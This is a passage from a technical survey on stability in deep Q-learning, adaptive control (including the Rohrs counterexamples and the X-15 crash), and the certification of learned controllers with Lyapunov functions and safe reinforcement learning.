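The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari games by using a neural network for $Q$. It has all the ingredients of the deadly triad, and trains on random samples from a memory of past moves, most of which come from older policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how often such networks diverge. They ran each of 336 settings three times on each of 57 games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. The settings differed in how the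 program computed the target, how many rewards it observed before using an estimate, how large the network was, and how strongly the program favoured past moves with large errors.

Rewards were at most 1 in size and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. The researchers called larger estimates soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. It was less common with target networks and with double Q-learning, which chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another. The version of double Q-learning that evaluates with the target network had soft divergence in about 10% of runs. Observing ten rewards before using an estimate lowered the rate for plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%. Larger networks had more soft divergence than small ones (67% against 53%), contrary to what the researchers expected.

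Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, and no run produced a numerical overflow. The researchers concluded that unbounded divergence is uncommon in deep Q-learning. But their optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that a parameter typically moves by no more than about the step size per update, here 0.0001, or roughly 125 over 1.25 million updates. By a rough worst-case count, the outputs of a network with four layers of the sizes they used would still be many orders of magnitude below overflow. The frequent recoveries are stronger evidence than the lack of overflow, but they don't show what would happen in longer runs.

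Divergence is easier to study in offline learning, where the data never change. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, describe a feedback loop they call self-excitation. Raising the estimate at one input also changes the estimates at others. The neural tangent kernel $k(x,x')$ measures this influence. It is the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its parameters at the two inputs. Suppose there is one transition, from $x$ to a next state-action pair $x^*$. Each update raises the target by more than the estimate when

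$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x).$$

With linear features, the kernel is $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$. In the two-state example from the previous section, where the estimates are $w$ and $2w$, the condition becomes $2\gamma > 1$, the same threshold as before.

For a whole dataset, let $X$ be the observed state-action pairs and $X^*$ the next states paired with the actions the network rates highest. The temporal-difference errors $u$ then follow $u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)u_t$ with step size $\eta$ and

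$$A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X),$$

where each $G$ is a table of kernel values. If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the errors diverge. For a two-layer network with plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the inverse of the error falls along a straight line and reaches zero at a finite step. From steps 450 to 500 of one run, Yue and colleagues predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network did collapse there. With Adam, they predict only polynomial growth, which for three layers is cubic, and their experiments agreed.

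The analysis assumes that the kernel's direction and the highest-rated actions eventually stop changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in their experiments but can't explain it. Their theory also doesn't cover slowly updated target networks or online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel.

### Which practical stabilizers have a proof

When Q-values are stored in a table, the induction proof still works with target networks, double Q-learning and targets that use several observed rewards. If rewards are in $[0,1]$ and every copy of the table has values in $[0,10]$, the targets stay in $[0,10]$. The proof also covers training on stored moves, because it allows any data.

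With linear features, only some of these methods remain safe. Double Q-learning diverges in the one-feature example because action 2 has the higher value in both copies once their weights are positive, which makes the target the same as with a target network alone. Using enough observed rewards does help. In the two-state example with equal sampling and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average update is stable only with at least 19 rewards, whereas Van Hasselt and colleagues tested at most ten.

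DQN also truncates, but it limits the whole temporal-difference error, not just the estimate in the target, so Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. In the two-state example with the error limited to $[-1,1]$, a positive $w$ settles at 25 under the average update, although the true value is 0. If the program updates only state 1, $w$ still grows without bound, but no longer exponentially.

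Yue and colleagues recommend layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size. It kept the estimates stable in their experiments. With 1% of the training data, it raised one standard method's total score on nine simulated locomotion tasks from about 50 to 300. An idealized case shows part of the reason. If all feature vectors have the same length, then $k(x^*,x) \le k(x,x)$ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so a single transition can't excite itself.

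This argument doesn't extend to several transitions. Suppose a program updates on only two transitions, equally often: from features $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1)$, and from $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $(0, -1)$. All four vectors have length 1, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the second parameter grows at rate $0.9\times0.6 - 0.36 = 0.18$. Yue and colleagues argue that normalization lowers the largest eigenvalue of $A$ by limiting the size of the matrix, but a small matrix can have a positive eigenvalue.

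The boundedness proofs from 2025 and 2026 concern linear estimates, and Liu and colleagues list nonlinear estimates as future work. With any network, truncating the estimates inside the target still keeps the targets within a known range, whatever values the parameters take. A proof would then have to show that training on bounded targets keeps the network's parameters bounded, a question that also arises in ordinary supervised training.

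## Adaptive control and the failure of proofs that ignored disturbances

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while the plant is running, so a stability proof has to bound both the parameters and the plant's state. By about 1980, control theorists had such proofs for a wide class of plants. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer's model included all of the plant's dynamics. In simulations where these assumptions did not hold, the parameters grew until the plant became unstable.

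Early work on adaptive control was for aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with speed and altitude. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the MIT rule of 1958, which adjusts the controller's parameters by gradient descent on the squared tracking error. The rule can cause instability when the adjustment lags behind the measured error. From the 1960s, researchers replaced it with update laws derived from Lyapunov functions.

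### A gain that adjusts itself

Take the plant $\dot x = ax + u$ with an unknown constant $a$. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer describes the desired behaviour with a reference model, here $\dot x_m = -x_m + r$, where $r$ is the command signal. The controller is $u = -kx + r$. With $k = a+1$ the plant would behave exactly like the model. Since $a$ is unknown, the program adjusts $k$ using the tracking error $e = x - x_m$:

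$$\dot k = g\,e\,x,$$

where $g > 0$ sets the speed of adaptation. If the task is only to bring the state to zero, then $r$ and $x_m$ are zero and $e = x$, which leaves

$$\dot x = (a-k)\,x, \qquad \dot k = g\,x^2.$$

For the Lyapunov function, add the squared state to the squared distance of the gain from $a+1$:

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2g}, \qquad \dot V = (a-k)\,x^2 + (k-a-1)\,x^2 = -x^2.$$

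$V$ can contain the unknown $a$ because only the proof uses $V$. Since $V$ never increases over time, and grows without limit as $|x|$ or $|k|$ does, the state and the gain stay bounded. The gain also never decreases, so it converges, and by LaSalle's principle the state goes to zero.

The gain need not converge to $a+1$. Solving the two equations gives its limit as

$$k_\infty = a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + g\,x_0^2}.$$

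With $a = g = 1$ and an initial gain of zero, the gain converges to 2.41 if the state starts at 1 and to 4.16 if it starts at 3. Any gain above $a$ stabilizes the plant, and the gain stops changing once the state is zero. The proof also works with $a + c$ in place of $a + 1$ for any $c > 0$, which gives $\dot V = -c\,x^2$.

### A constant disturbance makes the gain drift

Now add a constant disturbance $d$, such as a steady wind, so that $\dot x = (a-k)x + d$. For a large gain, the state settles near $d/(k-a)$. It never reaches zero, so the gain keeps growing:

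$$\dot k \approx \frac{g\,d^2}{(k-a)^2}, \qquad k - a \approx (3g\,d^2\,t)^{1/3}.$$

With $g = d = 1$, the excess gain $k-a$ grows from about 14 at time 1,000 to 144 at time 1,000,000. Over the same period the state falls from about 0.07 to 0.007, so a plot of the state alone would look like steady improvement.

The proof fails at its last equation, which becomes

$$\dot V = -x^2 + x\,d.$$

$V$ can now increase whenever $|x| < |d|$. A proof of ultimate boundedness allows $V$ to increase only inside a bounded region, but the region here is a strip that extends to arbitrarily large $k$. The negative term $-x^2$ does not depend on $k$, so nothing brings the gain back down. Along the drift, $\dot V \approx d^2/(k-a) - d^2/(k-a)^2$, which is positive once $k - a$ exceeds 1.

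A large gain does no harm in this idealized plant, but real actuators and sensors respond with a delay, which makes a large gain cause oscillation. Suppose $a = 1$ and the control signal passes through two lags, each with a time constant of 0.1. The plant is then stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2. With $g = d = 1$, the gain drifts past the upper limit after a little under 1,200 time units. Since this update law never lowers the gain, the plant can't recover.

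### The Rohrs counterexamples

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the standard algorithms failed in this way. Rohrs and colleagues had presented an earlier version in 1982, and people argued about it for years.

Their plant is

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,[u],$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor means $\dot y = -y + 2u$, and the designer knows only this part. The second factor is a fast, well-damped response with a time constant of about 0.07 seconds, which many engineers would leave out of a model. The controller is $u = k_y y + k_r r$, and both gains adapt.

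In the designer's model, the plant is stable for every $k_y$ below 0.5. With the second factor included, stability also requires $229 - 458k_y < 31\times259$, so $k_y$ must stay above −17.0. The simulations started at $k_y = -0.65$, well inside the stable range.

| Reference $r$ | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | none | No instability observed |
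| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output seems to settle, $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output seems to settle, $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so corrections at that frequency have the wrong sign and reinforce the error. A second mechanism, drift, doesn't require a special frequency. The update multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If a disturbance appears in both, the product has a non-zero average, and its integral grows without limit.

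The last run closely matches the scalar example. Once the output has settled, it equals $3/(1-2k_y)$, and the gain changes at the rate $-9/(1-2k_y)^2$. The gain therefore follows another cube-root law and passes −17 at about time 800. This estimate is consistent with the simulation, which became unstable within the 1,120 time units that Rohrs and colleagues plotted. They also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it.

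In a commentary printed with the paper, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant reference carries enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The pairs of gains that fit the data equally well therefore form a curve, and a disturbance can push the gains along it. A sinusoidal reference of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude would determine both gains. For cases where nobody can guarantee such a reference, he recommended monitoring the data and either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data".

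This property of the reference is called persistent excitation. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that it helps but warned against treating it as a cure-all. The reference in their first run satisfies the usual definition of sufficient excitation, yet the reference itself destabilized the plant. They also noted that an excited system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. Both sides agreed that the original proofs didn't justify using these controllers on real plants without further safeguards. The counterexample remains a test case for new update laws, including one by Nguyen at NASA.

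### The X-15 crash

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, before most of this theory existed. The rocket plane X-15-3 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

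The controller, the MH-96, raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold it there. This update was not Lyapunov-based. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 was reliable over 65 flights and handled better than fixed-gain controllers outside the atmosphere. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands had saturated the electronics and hidden the small oscillation that normally indicated too much gain, so the MH-96 kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable.

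Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of the last flight. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, later entered a spin, and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

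Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also blame the cockpit display and ground control, which kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. NASA's earlier report emphasized saturation more. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so using up their movement in one axis left none for the other.

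Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight with one control surface 80% less effective. Their model reproduced the drift in heading and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, whose proof accounts for saturation, the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a design. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they chose the 80% loss themselves to represent the electrical fault.

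The crash shows how adaptation can make a fault worse when the fault corrupts the signal that drives the adaptation. It is not evidence against the Lyapunov proofs, because the MH-96 had no such proof.

### Repairs and their costs

Each of the standard repairs stops the drift in the scalar example. The table shows where the gain and the tracking error settle for $a = g = d = 1$ without lags:

| Repair | Change | Final gain | Final error |
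|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | grows forever | tends to 0 |
| Leakage | Subtract $0.01k$ from $\dot k$ | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Dead zone | No update while $\lvert x\rvert \le 0.1$ | 11 | 0.1 |
| Projection | Keep $k \le 10$ | 10 | 0.11 |
| Persistent excitation | Constant reference $r = 2$ | 2.5 | 0 |

**Leakage**, or sigma-modification, supplies the missing term in $k$. The update becomes $\dot k = g\,x^2 - \sigma k$ with $\sigma > 0$. Write $k^* = a+1$ and use the same $V$ as before:

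$$\dot V = -x^2 + x\,d - \frac{\sigma}{g}\,k\,(k-k^*).$$

Two elementary inequalities separate the terms: $xd \le \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12d^2$ and $-k(k-k^*) \le -\tfrac12(k-k^*)^2 + \tfrac12k^{*2}$. For $\sigma \le 1$ they give

$$\dot V \le -\sigma V + \frac{d^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma k^{*2}}{2g}.$$

$V$ therefore ends up at or below $d^2/(2\sigma) + k^{*2}/(2g)$, so the state and the gain are ultimately bounded. The argument also covers time-varying disturbances if $d$ is their largest size. In the example, the bound on $V$ is 52, which keeps the gain below 12.2. The true final gain is 5.3, so the bound is loose. The proof doesn't cover the two lags, and a constant disturbance above about 6 would still push the gain past 16.2.

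Even when there is no disturbance, leakage slowly lowers even a correct gain until the plant becomes unstable again. The state then settles at $\sqrt{\sigma a/g}$, or 0.1, instead of zero.

Before it gets there, the system can go through bursting, in which long quiet periods end in short, large excursions. If the state starts at 1 and the gain at 0, the gain first rises to about 2.4 and the state becomes nearly zero. The gain then leaks away, falling below 1 after about 90 time units, but the state is so small by then that it takes more than 100 further units to become noticeable. By then the gain is about 0.3, and the state rises rapidly to about 0.7 before adaptation controls it. The cycle repeats with smaller bursts. Bursting can also occur without leakage, when gains drift until the plant oscillates and the oscillation provides enough information to correct them.

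One way to avoid this bias is to apply leakage only when the parameters leave a region known to contain the right values. *Regret Analysis* (2025) proves that all signals stay bounded under this rule when a program fits a linear model to data with bounded disturbances. The proof doesn't cover using the fitted parameters to control a plant.

A **dead zone** stops the update while the error is small. In the scalar example with $r = 0$, any width $\delta$ works for any constant disturbance, because we can choose $c = |d|/\delta$ in the proof, which makes $\dot V = -c\,x^2 + x\,d$ negative whenever the update is active. $V$ can still rise inside the dead zone, so *Nonparametric adaptive payload tracking for an offshore crane* (2025) replaces the first term of $V$ with a function that is zero there.

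A narrow dead zone requires a large gain. Halving the width to 0.05 raises the final gain from 11 to 21, which is too high for the plant with two lags. When the reference changes over time, the designer cannot choose $c$, because only $k = a+1$ matches the model. The proof then needs a dead zone at least as wide as the largest disturbance, so the designer has to know that disturbance's size.

**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a fixed set, as in stochastic approximation. If the set is convex and contains $k^*$, the proof still works, because projection removes only movement away from $k^*$. But the designer has to know such a set. If the set limits $k$ to 10 and $a$ is 12, the state diverges. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants with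 a fully measured state, for any initial plant state.

**Persistent excitation** leaves the update law unchanged. With a constant reference $R$, the tracking error goes to zero only if $k = a + 1 + d/R$, so the gain no longer drifts. A constant is enough here because there is only one parameter to determine. However, the plant has to stay at $R$ instead of zero, and the gain is off by $d/R$. If $R = 0.5$ and $d = -1$, then $k = a-1$, which makes the plant unstable. To rule this out for either sign of $d$, the reference has to be larger in magnitude than the disturbance, in line with Åström's condition on its amplitude.

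### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to avoid these drawbacks. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) argues that when the bounds on both the parameters and the disturbance are unknown, none of the older fixes can bring the state into a neighbourhood of any chosen size without drift. Its scheme, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression (DADS), is meant to achieve this for time-invariant plants. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the scheme to chains of nonlinear equations in which each state drives the one before it. The narrow dead zone above shows why such a guarantee may still require gains too large for a plant with unmodelled lags.

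*Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2025) proves that the effect of a disturbance is at most a fixed multiple of its size. Older proofs often showed only that a bounded disturbance leaves the state bounded, and the bound could be very large. The new controller also eliminates the error from a constant disturbance, without requiring persistent excitation. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) combines a dead zone with projection for linear plants that change over time, also without requiring it.

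Parameter drift is still a practical problem. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) points out that once a controller has suppressed most of the vibration, little information is left to guide the adaptation. It proposes stopping the adaptation when the vibration falls below a threshold, much as Åström suggested in 1985. The adaptation then has to restart if the plant changes.

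### Stability before optimality

Reinforcement learning is closely tied to adaptive control, and Sutton and colleagues called it "direct adaptive optimal control" in the title of a 1992 paper. The difference in priorities that Buşoniu and colleagues observed shows in the order of adaptive control's goals. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the first goal is to find a controller that keeps all signals bounded, the second is to learn the true parameters, and the last is optimization.

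Annaswamy and Fradkov also find parallels between the methods. Persistent excitation corresponds to exploration, which the Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum described in 1960. In his theory of dual control, a controller has to probe an unknown plant to learn about it, but cautiously enough to keep it stable. The modified update laws, such as leakage, correspond to regularization in machine learning. *Regret Analysis* notes that the match is exact for leakage, because subtracting a multiple of the parameters is the same as gradient descent on a squared penalty.

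These parallels suggest what to test in a reinforcement learning program that controls a plant while learning, but the proofs don't carry over. The leakage bound above relies on the cancellation between the plant's equation and the update law, which holds because the update law was designed for that plant. Adding weight decay to an arbitrary learning rule does not create this cancellation.

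## Certifying a controller that has been learned

Unlike a modern adaptive controller, a neural network that has learned to control a plant by trial and error comes without a Lyapunov function. Once training ends and the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the plant and the policy form an ordinary dynamical system, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k))$, and a Lyapunov function for this system would prove that the state stays bounded. It is hard to find one by hand because the policy is a neural network, and sum-of-squares software handles only polynomials.

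### Training a function and searching for its failures

The usual approach is to represent $V$ by a second neural network and train it too. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, trace this idea to theoretical papers of 1993 and 1994. Early versions had no rigorous check of the trained function. *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a 2019 paper by Chang, Roohi and Gao, combined training with such a check, in a loop that most later methods share:

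1. Choose a region of states and a network for $V$, often one whose structure guarantees that $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.
2. Sample states from the region and train the network to reduce the total violation of the decrease condition at those states. If the controller isn't fixed, train it at the same time.
3. Let a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates one of the inequalities.
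4. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 2.
5. If it proves that there is none, stop. Every sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the region is then certified.

The linear system from earlier sections, $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 4x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2$, is small enough to run the loop by hand. Let $V = x_1^2 + c\,x_2^2$, where $c$ is the only number to learn. Then

$$\dot V = -2x_1^2 + 8x_1x_2 - 2c\,x_2^2.$$

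Suppose training starts with $c = 1$ and the samples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where $\dot V$ is negative. The verifier finds $(1,1)$, where $\dot V = 4$. Making $\dot V$ negative there requires $c > 3$, so training moves to, say, $c = 3.5$. The verifier then finds $(2,1)$, where $\dot V = 1$, and making $\dot V$ negative there requires $c > 4$. With $c = 5$, $\dot V = -2(x_1-2x_2)^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the loop ends.

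The loop may never end. If the network is too small to represent a valid function, or if the controller does not stabilize the plant, the verifier keeps finding violations.

To verify neural networks, Chang and colleagues used a solver that decides whether a set of nonlinear inequalities can all hold at once. In 2023, Wu and colleagues turned the question into a mixed-integer linear program. Others, including Neustroev and colleagues, divide the region into cells and compute an upper bound on $\dot V$ in each cell.

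These bounds are often loose. In the example with $c = 5$, take the cell where $x_1$ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bounding the three terms of $\dot V$ separately gives an upper bound of 2.06, although $\dot V$ never exceeds −0.34 there. The verifier therefore halves the cell in both directions and recomputes the bound on each piece. After three rounds, every piece has a negative upper bound.

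Splitting makes the amount of computation grow quickly with dimension. Three rounds produce at most 64 pieces in two dimensions, but up to 262,144 in six. The initial grid grows too. With 100 intervals per dimension, it has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Better verifiers track how the terms depend on shared inputs, which tightens the bounds and reduces the splitting, but they can't remove this growth in general.

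Splitting cells also doesn't help at the equilibrium, where $\dot V = 0$, because the upper bound in any cell that contains it is at least zero. Many methods therefore leave out a small region around the equilibrium. They then prove only that the state is ultimately bounded, and convergence needs a separate argument, such as a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearized system.

### What sampled trajectories can prove

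A verifier needs the plant's equations, which may be unknown or hidden inside a simulator. The alternative is to test the inequalities on data. If a finished function satisfies them at $n$ independent random states, then with 95% confidence it violates them at no more than about $3/n$ of all states, or 0.03% when $n$ is 10,000. In two dimensions, the violations could still fill a patch with sides 1.7% as long as the region's, and many trajectories may pass through that patch.

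This rule doesn't apply to the data used for training, because the function was chosen to fit them. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound for that case. If a function with $k$ parameters satisfies the inequalities with some margin along $n$ training trajectories from random starts, the probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates them at any point is at most proportional to $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 parameters, bounding the violation rate at 1% takes on the order of 100,000 trajectories, times a constant that grows as the margin shrinks.

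The theorem assumes that all trajectories stay in a fixed bounded set, so it can't prove boundedness. It can only certify that a system already known to be bounded converges.

Boffi and colleagues also convert this probability into a statement about individual states by further assuming that trajectories that start close together stay close. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starting points leads to violations, those points can't fill a ball with more than that share of the volume. Every starting point far enough from the edge of the starting region therefore has a point nearby that leads to no violations, and $V$ behaves almost the same along both trajectories. So $V$ decreases everywhere on the trajectories from these starting points, except in a ball around the equilibrium that shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

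The distance to the nearest good start also depends on dimension. If the starts fill a ball of radius 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that distance may be 0.03 in two dimensions but 0.5 in ten. Reducing it to 0.03 in ten dimensions would require $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$.

A verifier's proof covers every state, but only in the model. If the data came from the real plant, a statistical guarantee applies to the plant itself, though only for most starting states.

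### Why a value function is almost a Lyapunov function

Reinforcement learning often produces an estimate of the policy's value function along with the policy, so it is natural to try that function first. Let $\ell(x)$ be the cost of one step under the policy and $J(x)$ the expected discounted cost from $x$ onwards, for a plant without randomness. The Bellman equation $J(x) = \ell(x) + \gamma J(x')$ gives

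$$J(x') - J(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\Bigl[\ell(x) - (1-\gamma)J(x)\Bigr].$$

The quantity $(1-\gamma)J(x)$ is a weighted average of the present cost and all future ones. $J$ therefore decreases exactly when the present cost is higher than this average. Without discounting, it decreases whenever the present cost is positive. With discounting, it can increase when costs have to rise before they fall, as they do for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly and must first swing it back and forth.

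*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) studies the scalar plant $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$ with stage cost $x^2 + u^2$ and discount factor $\gamma$. The optimal policy stabilizes the plant exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the state grows by 8% per step under this policy. The optimal discounted cost $J$ also increases, because the present cost, $1.85x^2$, is below the discounted average of present and future costs, $(1-\gamma)J = 1.99x^2$.

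If the policy does stabilize the plant but $J$ sometimes increases, Long and colleagues change two things. They add a residual term to $J$, which is a quadratic for linear plants and a neural network otherwise. They also require only that $V$ decrease on average over the next $M$ steps:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x), \qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x) \ge 1.$$

Here $x_i$ is the state $i$ steps after $x$, and the weights $\sigma_i$ are non-negative. If all of the next $M$ values were at least $V(x)$, their weighted average would be too. At least one must therefore be lower than $V(x)$, and the same argument applies from that state. In between, $V$ may rise, but if every weight is at least $\sigma_{\min}$, it stays below $M/\sigma_{\min}$ times its last low value. The trajectory may leave the sublevel set it started in, but it stays in a larger one.

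For example, in the linear system above with step size 1, the quadratic from the Lyapunov equation rises from 4.5 at $(0,1)$ to 8 and then falls to 0, so it fails the ordinary condition. With $M = 2$ and weights 0.5 and 1.5, the weighted average of the next two values is 2, which is below 4.5. The same weights work from every other state.

Any system that the averaged condition can prove stable can also be proved stable with an ordinary Lyapunov function. Long and colleagues give a formula for constructing that function by adding up $V$ over the next few states with rapidly shrinking weights, but the formula is wrong as stated. In the example it allows $V(x_k) + 0.2\,V(x_{k+1})$, which rises from 6.1 to 8. A sum with other weights does work when the $\sigma_i$ are constant. In the same example, $V(x_k) + 0.75\,V(x_{k+1})$ falls from 10.5 to 8 and then to 0. Averaging helps because a simpler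 function can be enough.

For the scalar plant, an earlier test with a quadratic residual certifies stability only for $\gamma$ above 0.81, while the true threshold is 1/3. Averaging over two steps lowers the bound to 0.62, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3. The gap comes from the test, which avoids computing the optimal policy for each discount factor. The one-step condition does not cause the gap, because $J$ is a multiple of $x^2$ for this plant and decreases at every step whenever the policy is stabilizing. Long and colleagues, however, present the gap as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis.

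### From sampled checks to verified regions

Long and colleagues then trained such functions for existing reinforcement learning policies on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They averaged over 15 steps for the pendulum and 20 for the cart-pole. Training on one graphics card took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole. The inequality held at all 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum and all one million sampled states of the cart-pole.

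Nobody ran a verifier on these policies, although the paper's abstract calls this certification. The cart-pole's state has four dimensions, so by the $3/n$ rule, a million samples without a violation still allow a violating patch with sides about 4% as long as the region's. The check also excluded a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole.

To get a proof, they trained small controllers together with their certificates and then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN. Yang and colleagues had done the same in 2024 with the ordinary one-step condition, which is the case $M = 1$. The table gives the volume of the certified region for each $M$, and the last column compares the largest region with the box of states that the verifier searched.

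| Plant | Dimensions | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=3$ | Share of box at $M=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 16% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 4% |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Long and colleagues searched for good weights at $M = 2$ and $3$, while $M = 1$ has none to choose. Each $M$ also has its own controller. The quadrotor's 4% sounds worse than it is, because in six dimensions a box with sides 59% as long would have the same volume. Larger $M$ also slows verification, since the verifier has to bound several successive states.

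The verified pendulum is also much easier to control than the sampled one. Its motor can exert about eight times the largest torque from gravity, so it can lift the pendulum directly. In the swing-up task, the motor can exert only a fifth of the largest torque from gravity. The controller networks in the verified tests are small, with eight units per layer. Long and colleagues list verifying full reinforcement learning policies and extending the work to high-dimensional robots as unsolved problems.

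### Learning under constraint

One can restrict a policy's actions while it learns instead of certifying it after training. If a Lyapunov function $V$ for the plant is available, the simplest way is to filter the actions. Dawson and colleagues describe a filter that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that makes $V$ decrease fast enough. For the plant $\dot x = x + u$ with $V = x^2$ and the requirement $\dot V \le -2V$, the action must satisfy $u \le -2x$ when $x$ is positive. If the policy proposes $u = -1.5$ at $x = 1$, the filter changes it to −2. The state then stays bounded whatever the policy proposes, including during training.

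The filter needs a model of the plant and a strong enough actuator. If $u$ can't go below −1, no action meets the requirement when $x$ is above 0.5, and when $x$ is above 1 the state grows whatever the controller does. Designers often add a barrier function, which certifies that the state never enters an unsafe set. Dawson and colleagues warn that the combination can deadlock when every safe direction leads away from the goal.

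When the plant is partly unknown, the certified region can grow with the data. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues published an algorithm that models the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The algorithm certifies a state only if $V$ decreases for every plant within the error bars. It explores inside the certified region, and the new data narrow the error bars, so it can certify more states.

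For example, suppose $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + g(x_k)$, and the data so far guarantee only that $|g(x)| \le c\,x^2$. Then $|x|$ is guaranteed to decrease while $0 < |x| < 0.5/c$. If new measurements lower $c$ from 1 to 0.5, the region grows from $|x| < 0.5$ to $|x| < 1$. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided $g$ is as smooth as the statistical model assumes.

Chow and colleagues (2018) used a Lyapunov function to limit an expected cost instead. They worked with constrained decision processes, which Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define as Markov decision processes with additional cost functions for the constraints. The method starts from a policy that keeps the expected total cost within budget and computes a function $L(x)$ that bounds the cost still to come. A new policy also stays within budget if, at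 every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bigl[d(x,a) + \mathbb E\,L(x')\bigr] \le L(x),$$

where $d$ is the constraint cost. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most $L$ at the start.

The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so it is easy to impose during training. Suppose $L = 3$ in the current state. A cautious action has cost 0 and leads to a state with $L = 2$, and a fast action has cost 1 and leads to a state with $L = 4$. If the policy takes the fast action with probability $p$, the condition is $5p + 2(1-p) \le 3$, so $p$ can be at most 1/3.

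This bounds a cost rather than the state. If each visit to an unsafe region costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the probability of ever entering the region is at most 5%, but the bound doesn't limit how far the state goes once inside. With neural networks, $L$ is only an estimate, so the guarantee is approximate.

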